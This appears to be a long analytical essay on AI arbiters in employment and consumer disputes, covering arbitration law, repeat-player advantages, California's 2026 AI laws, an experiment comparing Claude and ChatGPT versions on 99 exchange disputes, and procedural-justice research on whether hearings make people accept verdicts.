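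In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers interests that might justify such a right against the state, including participation and being given reasons, and finds no general case for it. He thinks there are better remedies for inaccurate or badly reasoned decisions than a human judge, and he leans towards a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up his position as a demand for better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

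Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that poor human decision-making does not necessarily mean machines would do better. Decisions about people, they say, involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle, and may never be. Choosing between a warning and dismissal for a worker whose father has just died is one such decision. But a manager may handle it badly too, and Solove and Matsumi's argument does not establish whether the manager or the algorithm would do worse.

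For workplaces, the most important reply is that many HR decisions already lack what Fuller and Waldron value. In most of the United States, a private employer can dismiss a worker without a hearing or a reason, unless a contract or a specific law prevents it. In Britain a worker can expect a meeting, but the person who holds it may not be the only one deciding. In *Ramphal v Department for Transport* (2015), a manager wrote in his first draft that a worker's misconduct was not deliberate and proposed a final written warning. After a series of comments from HR, he found gross misconduct and dismissed the worker. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that HR should advise on law and procedure and leave the question of guilt to the manager. Although no AI was involved, the concern was much the same as in Quebec, that somebody who had not held the hearing may have made the decision.

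Employers should fix their hearings, but a worker who faces a hearing now has to choose between the procedures that exist. If the manager has already made up their mind, the worker gains very little from having a human decide.

### If AI becomes more accurate

Several objections would weaken as the technology improved. In *ARIHQ*, the Superior Court of Quebec listed invented citations, a lack of discretion and human values, bias, leaks of confidential information and a loss of public trust. Better systems could reduce the invented citations and some of the bias, and a secure system could protect confidential files. The court's account of discretion is already partly dated, because it describes programs that follow a fixed logic to a predetermined result, which fits a tax calculator better than a language model. Public trust would not necessarily rise with these improvements, because people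 may distrust an accurate system or trust a bad one.

Fuller's argument would still apply to a highly accurate system that ignored what the parties said, but it would have much less force against one that followed their arguments and changed its answer for good reasons. Waldron's argument does not depend on accuracy, but it supports a human judge only for people who believe a machine cannot really listen.

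Answerability is the strongest argument for a human decision-maker. Even if an AI arbiter were wrong only once in 1,000 cases, the person it wronged would need someone who could review the case, admit the mistake and correct it. This is a strong reason to give a human the time and power to overturn the AI's decisions, but a weaker reason to require a human to make the first decision in every case.

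If the accused has a right to a human decision, they can presumably give it up. The worker in the firm of twelve, whose only judge is the owner who brought the charge, might gladly do so. But a bullying complaint involves two workers. The accused may want the human manager to decide because the two are old friends, and the complainant may want the AI for the same reason. The complainant also has evidence to present and a view of what happened, so Fuller's and Waldron's arguments apply to both workers and don't determine which of them should choose.

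## The case that AI judging will favour employers and companies

When one worker accuses another of bullying, their employer usually chooses who decides the complaint. An employer that buys an AI arbiter can also choose the model, write its instructions and keep the records of every case. Some critics consider this control the main danger.

An employer can end up with an AI judge that favours it without being dishonest. Suppose a retail chain tries three AI systems on 500 of its old disciplinary cases. All three seem competent, but one upholds the managers' decisions slightly more often. The head of HR believes the managers were usually right, so concludes that this system is the most accurate and buys it. The chain then instructs it to treat a manager's signed statement as reliable unless a document contradicts it. After a year the chain has the logs of 900 more cases, and its lawyers can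 see which kinds of dismissal letter survive an appeal. A cashier who appeals against a dismissal has not seen the test results, the instructions or the logs, and will probably never use the system again.

Legal scholars call a party like the chain a repeat player, because it appears in many disputes before the same decision-makers. Researchers have little evidence yet on how repeat players fare before AI arbiters in real workplaces, but a good deal on how they fare before human arbitrators.

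### Clauses that workers and customers don't negotiate

In *Forced Robot Arbitration* (2024), David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, expects AI judges to spread in the United States through the arbitration that companies impose on customers and workers. He traces this kind of arbitration to the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, which the Supreme Court has read very broadly since the 1980s. The Court has held that the Act overrides state laws that obstruct arbitration, and that it covers claims under federal statutes such as the age discrimination law.

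Companies responded by putting arbitration clauses in their standard contracts. Horton cites a study that found these clauses in 81 per cent of the consumer contracts of the hundred largest American companies. He also cites an estimate that they bind 60 million non-union workers. A new employee may sign the clause along with the tax forms. Since 2022 a federal law has let workers avoid these clauses in cases of sexual harassment or assault, but the clauses still cover most other workplace claims.

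In 2011 the Supreme Court also let companies use arbitration clauses to block class actions, in which one case covers many people with the same complaint. Hardly anyone will arbitrate alone over a $30 overcharge. In the 2010s AT&T had as many as 165 million customers and faced fewer than 100 arbitrations a year.

Lawyers for workers and customers then responded by filing thousands of separate claims at once, because arbitration providers often require the company to deposit around $1,500 for each claim. JAMS, a large private provider, asked Uber for $18 million to handle the claims of about 12,500 drivers. Amazon faced 75,000 claims and dropped its arbitration clause for customers in 2021. Verizon tried to limit the same lawyers to ten related cases at a time, but a court refused to enforce the limit against 2,712 customers because their cases could have stayed open for over 150 years.

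Companies have a strong reason to want an AI arbiter, because it could decide thousands of such claims without an arbitrator's fee for each one. Workers could no longer threaten companies with a huge bill, which is often their best way to force a settlement. But drivers with good claims might benefit from getting decisions within weeks.

Horton thinks AI would gain acceptance more easily in arbitration than in the courts. The US Constitution requires judges, but not arbitrators, to take an oath and receive a salary. Parties to an arbitration can also agree to almost any procedure. Judge Richard Posner once put the limit at trial by battle or, "more doubtfully, by a panel of three monkeys". And arbitrators often give no reasons, so an unexplained decision from a machine would be less unusual.

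Part of Horton's account is out of date. He wrote mainly about programs that predict the result of one narrow type of case. Blue J, for example, uses the answers to 21 questions to predict whether a Canadian tax court would class someone as an employee, and it is more than 90 per cent accurate. He thought AI was probably decades away from replacing judges who hear all kinds of cases, and he said little about language models. Language models can now write a reasoned decision on almost any written dispute, so companies could automate many more kinds of claim than he expected.

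### Must courts enforce a clause that sends disputes to an AI?

If the Federal Arbitration Act covers decisions by AI, courts must generally enforce contract clauses that require them, and states can do little to stop the practice. Horton argues that the Act does not cover such decisions. It protects agreements to settle a dispute "by arbitration" but does not define the term. American courts usually give the words of a statute the ordinary meaning they had when it was passed. Law dictionaries of the period described arbitration as a decision by "persons" whom the parties had chosen, and defined a person as a human being, as opposed to a thing.

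Other parts of the Act also suggest that arbitrators must be human. If the chosen arbitrator cannot serve, a court can appoint a replacement, who acts as if "he or they" had been named in the contract. In 2022 a federal appeals court relied partly on similar pronouns when it held that an AI cannot be an inventor under patent law. The Act also lets courts annul an award for "evident partiality or corruption" in the arbitrators, and Horton says machines are incapable of either.

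He accepts that an old law can apply to new technology, as a 1925 law on "news media" could apply to television. But he argues that replacing the human decision-maker produces something other than arbitration.

The dictionaries are Horton's best evidence, though a court might answer that they mentioned persons only because nothing else could arbitrate in 1925. His point about partiality is weaker, because he warns later in the same article that an AI could repeat the prejudices in the decisions it learned from, and many people would call such a system partial. As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on his reading.

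If Horton is right, each state can decide for itself whether to allow AI arbitration. A state could, for example, ban it for workers but allow it between two building firms. Horton prefers this to a national ban or federal protection, because nobody knows how AI arbitration will turn out and states can try different rules. He admits that the first effect might be close to a national ban. About twenty states have adopted a model law that defines an arbitrator as an "individual", and they would have to change it to let an AI decide. Smiley and colleagues (2025), in *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, give France and the United Arab Emirates as examples of countries that already require a human arbitrator.

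Horton's argument helps workers much less if a human signs the decision. He suggests that courts could still call a procedure arbitration if a human arbitrator consults an AI but does not treat its answer as conclusive. The American Arbitration Association's system would probably count as arbitration, since its human arbitrator can rewrite the draft award. A company could then pay someone to approve AI drafts, and a worker would have to prove that this person had not really decided anything.

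### California's laws of September 2026

California has since restricted both AI arbitration and AI discipline. On 30 September 2026, its governor signed SB 574, which forbids arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI and makes them fully responsible for their awards (GovBuddy, *SB 574*, 2026).

An early version of the bill banned arbitrators from delegating "any part" of their decision-making. The law firm Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) concluded that this version would have kept the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator out of cases based in California. Legislators later loosened the bill but kept a ban on delegation, as Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026) reports. Courts may now have to decide whether an arbitrator who edits and signs an AI's draft has delegated the decision,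 much as the Quebec court did in *ARIHQ*. A company might also argue that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides the ban. On Horton's reading, that argument should fail if an AI decides alone, but would have a better chance if a human signs the decision.

The other law, SB 947, applies inside firms. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) explains that an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If the employer relies primarily on one, a human must "corroborate" the result. The employer must then tell the worker that it used the system and, on request, describe the data about the worker that went into the decision. It also may not use such a system to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and act against those workers. *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections*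 (2026) reports that the governor signed this bill on the same day.

SB 947 gives workers in California notice that a system was involved and an account of the data, two of the things the cashier lacked. But the employer still chooses the system and can have another of its managers corroborate the result.

### How repeat players do before human arbitrators

A California law also made possible some of the best research on repeat players. Arbitration is normally private, but the law makes providers publish basic facts about their consumer and employment cases. Colvin (2011), in *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration*, used these reports to study every case that the American Arbitration Association handled nationwide under employers' own arbitration schemes from 2003 to 2007. Of 3,945 cases, 1,213 ended in an award. He counted any payment of damages, however small, as a win for the employee.

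Employees won 21.4 per cent of the arbitration cases in Colvin's data, and half of the winners received $36,500 or less. In an earlier study, employees won 36.4 per cent of the federal discrimination trials, but Colvin warns that the two sets of cases may have been quite different. Comparing employers within arbitration is safer. Colvin classed an employer as a repeat employer if it had more than one case in the data.

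| Cases that ended in an award | Number of cases | Employees won |
|---|---|---|
| Employer with one case | 367 | 31.6% |
| Repeat employer, all cases | 845 | 16.9% |
| Repeat employer, arbitrator heard only one of its cases | 628 | 18.6% |
| Repeat employer, arbitrator heard several of its cases | 216 | 12.0% |

The average award, counting losses as zero, was $40,546 against employers with one case and $16,134 against repeat employers.

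Arbitrators may favour employers who could hire them again. Employers paid all of the arbitration fees, apart from a small filing fee, in 97 per cent of the cases Colvin studied. Employers may also learn which arbitrators tend to side with them. But Colvin lists innocent explanations as well. Large employers can afford better lawyers, know the procedure, may treat their staff more fairly in the first place, and may settle the strongest claims before a hearing.

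Early settlement alone could produce a large gap between the rates at which small and large employers lose. In a hypothetical example, a small firm and a large firm each face 100 claims, 40 of them strong, and the arbitrator never makes a mistake. The small firm settles nothing and loses 40 per cent of its cases. The large firm's lawyers recognise 30 of the strong claims and settle them, so those workers are paid without a hearing. The firm then loses 10 of the remaining 70 cases, or 14 per cent, even though the arbitrator treated both firms alike.

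This explanation fits the gap between the first two rows of the table better than the gap between the last two, which both cover repeat employers. Colvin finds the second gap more worrying, since it may mean that arbitrators favour their regular customers or that employers pick friendly arbitrators. The gap could also reflect employer size, because the largest employers have the most cases and so are the most likely to meet the same arbitrator twice.

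Later research clearly shows that experienced employers do better, but it is much less certain that arbitrators reward them for repeat business. Horton cites a study by Colvin and Mark Gough of 2,802 awards, in which an employee's odds of winning fell with each extra arbitration the employer had been through. According to Disputing's *Employment Arbitration After the Revolution*, Horton and Andrea Chandrasekher found that employees won 18 per cent of cases and did worse against the employers that arbitrated most often, but that it made no difference whether the arbitrator had seen the employer before.

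### Knowing which arbitrator to pick

Financial disputes show more clearly how firms choose their judges. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) studied roughly 5,000 disputes between American customers and their financial advisers from 1998 to 2019. FINRA, which regulates brokers, gives both sides a random list of arbitrators. Each side strikes some names and ranks the rest, and the best-ranked arbitrator who remains gets the case.

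Choosing an arbitrator who is one standard deviation more industry-friendly than average, a fairly ordinary difference, reduces the customer's award by 14 percentage points of the amount claimed. On a typical $240,000 claim, that is $33,600.

Egan and colleagues found that industry-friendly arbitrators were 50 per cent more likely to be chosen than consumer-friendly ones. If both sides knew the arbitrators equally well, each would strike out those who favoured the other, and leaning either way would not help an arbitrator get chosen. In the 536 cases where the researchers could see the whole list of candidates, brokerage firms were better than customers at removing arbitrators who favoured the other side. The firms reportedly keep private rankings for this purpose. Their advantage grew with experience and shrank when the customer hired a lawyer who specialised in arbitration.

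Early settlement does not easily explain this, because the comparison is between arbitrators on the same random list. It could still contribute if firms settle more often after drawing a consumer-friendly arbitrator.

FINRA pays arbitrators only for the cases they hear, so an arbitrator who wants work has a reason to please the side that researches arbitrators more thoroughly. Egan and colleagues fitted a mathematical model of this competition to the data and estimate that choosing arbitrators without asking either side would raise the average award by about $60,000. About 60 per cent of that comes from the firms' skill at striking out candidates. The other 40 per cent comes from the whole pool of arbitrators becoming more favourable to the industry, which even a well-informed customer cannot avoid. In the same model, doubling arbitrators' pay lowers the average award by $45,000, because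 arbitrators compete harder for each case. These are estimates from a model of one industry, but the same incentive would exist wherever one side knows much more about the judges than the other.

The company selling an AI model has an interest in being rehired, even though the model itself has none. If employers can compare how often rival products find for the employer and workers cannot, sellers face the same pressure as FINRA's arbitrators. The comparison is also far easier with software, because an employer can run thousands of old cases through a model before signing the contract, while it may have only a handful of past awards from a human arbitrator.

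An employer or company can keep using a copy of the model to rehearse its arguments. Two of the lawyers among Er and colleagues foresee parties doing this with "shadow" models that imitate the AI arbitrator. Whether a better-argued case changes an AI's verdict is a separate question that experiments can answer.

Software has one advantage for workers, which is that it is much easier to test than thousands of individual arbitrators. A union or regulator with access to the same model could run the same tests and publish the results. But an employer that controls the system may have no reason to grant that access.

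### Ninety-nine customers and three AI models

*The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, published by Wolters Kluwer in July 2026, reports an experiment by Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean on how much the choice of model matters. They used 99 real disputes between customers and Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. The customers complained of unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and unrecognised charges. Lemon sends some of these disputes to Kleros, an online service that uses randomly chosen panels of ordinary users as juries.

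The researchers gave ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 the same cases, instructions and decision rules as the human jurors. ChatGPT ruled for the customer in 3 cases and Claude in 14. Claude's total was closer to the jurors'.

They then ran the cases through the next version of Claude, Opus 4.8. It reached the same verdict in 88 of the 99. Ten of the other 11 changed from a win for the customer to a win for Lemon, and one changed the other way. This left customers with 5 wins and raised Lemon's share from 86 to 95 per cent. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 85 tries, so chance is a poor explanation.

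The models' written reasons suggest that this happened because the newer version was stricter about the burden of proof, the rule for who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. It expected customers to prove their claims from the documents in the file. It also read unclear contract terms in Lemon's favour.

In one case a customer disputed a payment of about $60 on a card unused since 2022. Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had authorised the payment. Opus 4.7 found a strong case of fraud and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 also found Lemon's defence weak but still required the customer to prove the claim. It treated the fact that the money had gone to a legitimate payment processor as a sign of a data breach elsewhere more than of a failure by Lemon.

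A company that knew this could name Opus 4.8 in its contracts. It could also get the same benefit by accident when its supplier updated the software, and its customers might never find out.

The three researchers are Kleros's founder and chief executive (Ast), its director of research (George) and a member of its supervisory board (Dean). Kleros sells decisions by panels of randomly chosen jurors, so it benefits if people distrust a single AI judge. The team has published its data, so others can check the counts. But the data cover only one set of 99 disputes at one company, and the published account does not show how often the same version would change its verdict if asked again.

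### A stricter judge may still be a fair one

The results do not show that Opus 4.8 is biased. Customers made the claims in these disputes, so a judge who demands more proof from claimants will rule against more customers. The same judge might rule for more customers if a bank were suing them over unpaid loans, at least where they turned up to defend themselves. According to the researchers, the one verdict that moved towards a customer followed the same logic as the other ten.

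A fairer test for bias would swap the roles, with Lemon claiming $60 from the customer on equally thin evidence, to see whether the model is just as strict with Lemon. Nobody established which customers had really been cheated, so the experiment had no correct verdicts to compare the rulings against. Opus 4.7 ruled for customers at a rate closer to that of the human jurors, but the jurors may have been too generous.

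Reading unclear terms in Lemon's favour is harder to defend as mere strictness. Courts in many countries read unclear terms in a standard contract against the company that wrote it, since the customer had no say in the wording.

Even an impartial rule about proof can help one side far more than the other. A customer who never made a payment cannot produce the login records for it, but the exchange can. A judge can allow for this by counting it against a company when it fails to produce records it ought to have. Opus 4.7 nearly did this in the $60 case. Choosing between the two versions is therefore partly a decision about who should bear the loss when the evidence doesn't settle a case. Legislatures and courts normally make that decision in public.

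An AI judge that demands strong evidence would help workers at some stages of a dispute and employers at others. An employer has to show that a worker who wrote three hostile messages deserved a final warning, so a strict judge might reject a weak disciplinary case. If the worker were later dismissed and claimed unpaid overtime, the worker would have to prove the claim, often while the employer held the time records. An employer that could choose a lenient model for discipline and a strict one for workers' claims would have an advantage at both stages, even if each model applied the same standard to both sides.

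### Approved lists, disclosure and panels

Three researchers writing for Wolters Kluwer suggest adapting arbitration's existing safeguards. An institution could keep a list of approved models. Each decision would include a record of which model and version made it, and a party could object to a model with a known leaning. Several models could also decide each case together.

An approved list would keep out bad systems, but a company could still choose the model on it most favourable to employers. The work of Egan and colleagues suggests that neither side should choose the model. An independent body could pick it and pay its supplier a flat fee, so the supplier would earn nothing extra by favouring employers. That body would need its own funding, because an arbitration provider that depends on fees from companies has much the same incentive to favour them as an arbitrator who does.

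Disclosing which model version decided a case takes little effort, and without it nobody could discover that an update had changed the results. On its own, though, disclosure mostly helps the side that already has the data. The name "Opus 4.8" is very informative to a company that has run 5,000 old cases through that model, but not to a cashier. Disclosure would be more useful if the provider also published how often each version ruled for workers and for employers, broken down by who brought the claim. A worker's lawyer would then have grounds for an objection. The provider should also retest every new version on the same set of old cases before using it on real ones.

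The researchers are most hopeful about panels of AI judges. AI models cost so little to run that dozens could vote on a $60 dispute, which the researchers compare to the huge citizen juries of ancient Athens. Panels can reduce error. If three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time.

Suppose ChatGPT 5.5 and the two versions of Claude had decided the 99 Lemon cases by majority vote. The two Claudes agreed on four wins for customers. ChatGPT ruled for customers in three cases, which could have added at most three more. Customers would therefore have won between four and seven cases, compared with 14 when Opus 4.7 decided alone. Whoever chose the panel would have largely determined the result, even though no single model decided the cases alone. Drawing the members at random from a larger pool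 would stop a company from picking them, but the company could still lobby over which models belong in the pool.

The models' mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. Companies train the models on much of the same text and by similar methods, so the models may share faults in a way that a random group of citizens would not. If every model misjudges the same 10 cases in 100, a panel of 300 models will get those 10 wrong too. For example, if every model took an old joke between friends as a hostile message, the worker who sent it would lose by a unanimous vote.

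## Does a fair hearing make people accept a verdict?

A worker who loses before an AI arbiter can appeal, sue or accept the result. Bridget McCormack expects people who feel heard to accept a loss more readily, and fifty years of research on human judges, arbitrators and managers mostly supports her. The research also found that people can feel heard even when nothing they say could change the decision.

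An arbitration programme in New Jersey showed how much people want a hearing. In the 1980s the state's courts had a long backlog, so it sent car-accident claims worth up to $15,000 to a short, informal arbitration whose result the parties could reject. Officials expected cases to finish sooner, but MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, a review of research on procedural justice, reports that they took longer and that more of them ended in a hearing. The share settled privately fell from 92 to 45 per cent.

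In surveys, both claimants and defendants rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning or saving money. Some may also have gone to a hearing simply because it had become cheap. AI arbiters would make hearings cheaper still, so a court that adopts them to shorten its queue could find that more people choose a hearing.

### Control over the process and over the result

In the 1970s John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, compared ways of settling disputes by who holds two kinds of control. Decision control is the power to shape the result directly. Process control is the power to influence which evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears.

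Two colleagues who bargain over a shift rota control both the process and the decision. If they go to a mediator, they give up some control over the process but can still refuse a deal. In an American or British court, they would give up control over the decision but choose their own evidence and arguments. If a manager investigates, picks the evidence and decides alone, the worker controls neither the process nor the decision. Acas expects British employers to give workers the right to present evidence and call witnesses, which returns some process control to them.

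Thibaut and Walker described several procedures to American students, leaving out words such as "judge" and "lawyer", and asked which was fairest. A strong majority chose the one in which each side has its own advocate to present its case and a third party decides. Researchers later found the same preference in European countries where judges lead the investigation. People in Asian countries tended to split their support between this procedure and mediation.

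Real litigants have similar preferences. *How litigants evaluate the characteristics of legal procedures* reports a survey of 413 people in California, Oregon and Utah whose civil cases had just begun. They preferred to have a third party in control and a lawyer speaking for them, and they least liked procedures in which they would talk freely with the other side.

Thibaut and Walker proposed that people who have to give up the decision want control over what goes into it, because they expect this to produce a fairer result.

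### What makes a procedure seem fair

In 1980 Gerald Leventhal, an American psychologist, proposed six rules that people use to judge whether a procedure is fair. An employer can break any of them in a disciplinary case.

| Rule | What it requires | How a disciplinary procedure might break it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Treat similar cases alike | A top salesman gets a quiet word for messages that earned someone else a final warning |
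| Bias suppression | Keep self-interest and prejudice out of the decision | The manager who received the hostile messages also holds the hearing |
| Accuracy | Decide on good information | The manager reads three messages and ignores the rest of the thread |
| Correctability | Give people a way to overturn mistakes | The director who hears the appeal may check only that each meeting took place |
| Representativeness | Consider the concerns of everyone affected | The manager hears the accused worker but never speaks to the colleague who complained |
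| Ethicality | Respect basic moral standards | HR promises a witness confidentiality and then shows the statement to the whole team |

Tom Tyler, an American psychologist, studied the same subject in *What is Procedural Justice?* (1988), which drew on interviews with 652 people about their recent dealings with the police or the courts. This and later work led to a shorter list, which the American Judges Association's *Procedural Fairness and Public Satisfaction* recommends to judges: voice, neutrality, respectful treatment and trust.

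A disciplinary meeting would meet all four if the manager let the worker explain the messages before deciding, applied the same rule to everyone, and spoke politely, and if the worker believed the manager was trying to do the right thing.

The two lists overlap, but an outsider can check some items much more easily than others. An inspector with the case file can see whether the manager read the whole thread. The worker's trust is harder to check, and it may be mistaken. *How do the courts create popular legitimacy?* found that the public's view of American courts depended most on whether judges seemed trustworthy and concerned about people, and less on whether they let people state their case and stayed neutral. That should worry anyone who relies on trust as a safeguard, because a kind manner costs an employer far less than a proper investigation, and almost nothing if a language model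 produces it.

### Litigants who could refuse and workers who could sue

Studies of what people did after a hearing are more convincing than interviews, where it is easy to say that the hearing was fair. Two of the best such studies come from the psychologist Allan Lind and his colleagues.

Lind, Kulik and colleagues (1993), in *Individual and Corporate Dispute Resolution*, studied people and companies in American federal lawsuits over injuries and contracts. The courts had sent these cases to arbitration, but either party could reject the award and go to trial. MacCoun reports that, in the pooled data from courts in nine states, the decision to accept an award was linked more strongly to how fair the procedure seemed (0.47) than to the size of the award (0.20), on a common statistical scale where 0 means no link. Companies and individuals both relied heavily on perceived fairness.

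Winning still mattered in this study, but mostly indirectly. Litigants who were pleased with the award tended to think better of the procedure, and those who thought well of the procedure tended to accept the award. Some may have decided to accept for other reasons, such as running out of money, and then described the hearing more favorably. So the strong link between thinking well of the procedure and accepting the award doesn't prove that making a hearing fairer would raise acceptance by the same amount.

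The second study is closer to workplace disputes. Lind, Greenberg and colleagues (2000), in *The winding road from employee to complainant*, interviewed 996 people who had recently lost their jobs. The best predictors of whether someone considered or filed a claim for wrongful termination were how they felt the employer had treated them when it let them go and how much they expected to win. The researchers interviewed 163 of them again four months later, and the timing suggested that poor treatment led to claims, not merely that people thought worse of the employer after deciding to sue. However, employers that handle dismissals decently may also have better reasons for them, which would reduce claims too.

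MacCoun cites a research estimate that employers could have saved $13,200 per dismissal by making workers feel they were being treated honestly and respectfully. For a firm that dismissed 500 people, that would be $6.6 million.

The saving comes from claims that workers don't bring, and some of those claims might be valid. Suppose a warehouse illegally dismisses two workers for reporting a blocked fire exit. One is told by text message and sues, while the other gets an hour with a sympathetic manager and a reference, and doesn't sue. The second dismissal was just as illegal, but the claim that worker didn't bring would count towards the saving.

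Workers who still have their jobs seem to think similarly. Bies and Tyler (1993), in *The "Litigation Mentality" in Organizations*, surveyed 141 employees and found that the perceived fairness of company rules and procedures was the main factor in whether they would consider going to court. They were describing what they might do, so the study of dismissed workers is better evidence.

### When procedure matters most

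Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, reviewed 45 studies and found that the effect of a fair procedure typically depends on the result, and vice versa. A fair procedure makes the biggest difference to people who do badly. A worker who gets a final warning will probably resent it much more if the manager refused to listen, while a worker who gets the promotion they wanted may hardly care that the manager was brusque. Bobocel and Brockner (2024) report the same pattern in their summary, and add that fairness matters more to people who feel uncertain about themselves or their surroundings.

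In meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many studies, perceived fairness of procedure and of outcome each have some effect of their own. The two effects are hard to separate, because people who think they got a fair result usually also think the procedure was fair. In one meta-analysis in MacCoun's review, the correlation between the two judgements was 0.64, where 1 would mean they always moved together.

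This evidence concerns attitudes more than behaviour, and the two can differ widely. Tyler and Yuen Huo asked Californians about their encounters with the police and courts. The link between willingness to accept the decision and trust in the officials was 0.46, compared with 0.32 for fair treatment and 0.09 for how fair the result seemed. When the researchers measured compliance directly, the links were 0.12 for trust, 0.06 for fair treatment and 0.07 for how fair the result seemed. Tyler and Huo thought people might comply out of fear, whatever they felt about the decision.

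Similarly, a worker on a final warning might stop sending angry messages because they accept the warning or because another offence would get them fired. Declining to appeal is a better sign of acceptance, but only if the worker can appeal without annoying the person who sets their shifts.

When Linda Skitka and David Houston gave some people independent evidence that a defendant was innocent, those people thought a conviction was unfair however properly the court had conducted the trial. This limit on the effect of fair procedure may matter a great deal in disciplinary cases. MacCoun finds the result hard to reconcile with the studies of real litigants, who presumably also feel strongly about their own cases and yet respond to procedure.

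The kind of dispute could explain some of the difference. Few people know exactly what a whiplash injury is worth, so someone who receives $9,000 instead of $14,000 has to guess whether the arbitrator was wrong, and a careful hearing is useful evidence that the award was right. A worker who receives a warning for a message they never sent knows that the verdict is wrong, and a careful hearing would probably do much less to make them accept it. Most research on whether people accept court and arbitration awards concerns the first kind of dispute, so it may overstate how readily workers accept findings about plain facts.

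### Why people want to be heard

According to Thibaut and Walker's instrumental account, people value having a say because it may improve the result. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) supports this with evidence that people who have a say expect to get what they want.

Lind and Tyler prefer a relational account, in which people learn from a hearing where they stand in a group they care about. Tyler and Meares (2014) argue that people judge how a legal authority views them and their groups by how it treats them. A nurse whose manager sets aside an afternoon to hear her side learns that the hospital takes her seriously, even if she loses.

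The relational account fits some findings that the instrumental one does not. In one study of American workers and their supervisors, and another of Japanese and Western teachers in Japan, people gave more weight to fair treatment when a dispute was within their own group, and more weight to whether they won when it was with another group. If people valued voice only as a means to a better result, it is not obvious why group membership should matter.

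Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested the two accounts against each other. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. Each system wrongly rejected 10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants, and some offered a human review after a rejection. Someone who wants a review only to fix mistakes should value it much more at the 30 per cent error rate than at 10 per cent, because three times as many qualified applicants are wrongly rejected.

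Offering a review raised the chance that a job seeker chose a system by about 16 percentage points, and the increase barely changed with the system's error rate. This is evidence against the view that people value reviews only for correcting errors, but it isn't decisive. The job seekers didn't know how well the reviews worked, and some may have assumed that a firm with a bad system would also run bad reviews. Others may have considered a right of appeal good without working out how much it would help them.

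Cropanzano (2001) describes a third account, in which people care about fairness because it is morally right. This would explain why someone can be angry about a stranger's sham hearing when they stood to gain no money or status from it.

These accounts lead to different predictions about an AI arbiter. If people want voice because it improves the result, they should be content with a machine that reads everything they submit and changes its answer when they make a good point. They should lose interest in voice if they learn that the machine never changes its answer. An employer could win them over by showing, for example, that workers' statements had led the system to drop 60 of the last 400 charges.

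If people want confirmation of their standing, the figures would help less. A program is not a colleague or a fellow citizen, so people can infer little from its attention about what the group thinks of them. But they could infer a good deal from the employer's choice to use it. One firm might introduce an outside AI arbiter so that workers no longer have to plead with the boss who accused them, and might give them every document and plenty of time. Another might use the same product because it doesn't think a cleaner's grievance is worth an hour of a manager's time. On the relational account, workers in the two firms would feel very differently about the software.

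Laboratory research in *When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (2000) found that people's motivation to voice a grievance depended on characteristics of the authority hearing it. Still, *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) found that a hearing raised fairness ratings for AI judges as well as human ones.

Lind and Kees van den Bos developed a theory that people often cannot tell whether an authority is trustworthy, so they use the fairness of its procedure as a shortcut. In experiments, voice affected people's judgements less once they knew the authority's record, whether good or bad. Most workers would know nothing about a new AI arbiter, so they might put a lot of weight on whether it seemed to listen, which its designers can easily arrange.

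### Hearings that cannot change the result

In 1990 Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether people value a say that has no influence. They gave students a work task and randomly assigned them to three groups. In the first, the experimenter set the workload without asking anyone's opinion. In the second, he described a demanding workload as a tentative plan, listened to the students and then adjusted it towards what they wanted. In the third, he announced the workload, said the decision was final, invited comments anyway and then repeated the decision.

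The students who spoke before the decision gave the highest fairness ratings, but some of their satisfaction may have come from seeing the experimenter make a concession. The third group's ratings are more revealing because those students knew that their comments could change nothing. They still rated the procedure as significantly fairer than the students who had no say did, and they even felt that they had more control.

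A workload in a short experiment matters much less than a job, and students may be unusually forgiving of an experimenter they'll never meet again. But the experimenter admitted that the decision had already been made, which an employer would probably not do at the start of a hearing. The researchers expected that letting people speak when they couldn't change the decision would work better if the decision-maker hid this from them.

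MacCoun describes an American injury case in which the lawyers and a judge agreed on a settlement while the clients were absent. Her lawyer warned that the claimant might refuse it because she wanted a proper hearing, so the judge put on a robe and let her give her account from the witness chair of an empty courtroom. She then accepted the settlement. It may have been a good settlement, and she may have been glad to speak, but the judge had nothing left to decide when she did, and it seems unlikely that she knew this.

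MacCoun also recalls an insurance executive who asked how to make customers' meetings with claims staff more formal, so that fewer customers would contest the result. The executive had understood the research correctly. MacCoun calls procedural fairness a "double-edged sword" because people's wish to be heard and treated with dignity helps them live with decisions they dislike, but also lets those in power use a pleasant procedure to distract from an unfair result.

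Software would make this much easier to do on a large scale. A chatbot could interview 10,000 customers in a night, thank each one for explaining and reject every claim. Even a feature offered in good faith, such as the American Arbitration Association's check that its summary of each party's case is correct, could make people feel heard whether or not their corrections affected the award.

Letting people speak without giving them any influence over the result does not always make them more willing to accept it. Robert Folger, an American psychologist, found in the 1970s that giving people a say can leave them more resentful than giving them none, for example when they learn that others also think the result is unfair. Researchers call this the frustration effect. A likely reason, as Hildreth and colleagues' findings suggest, is that an invitation to speak raises hopes that are then disappointed.

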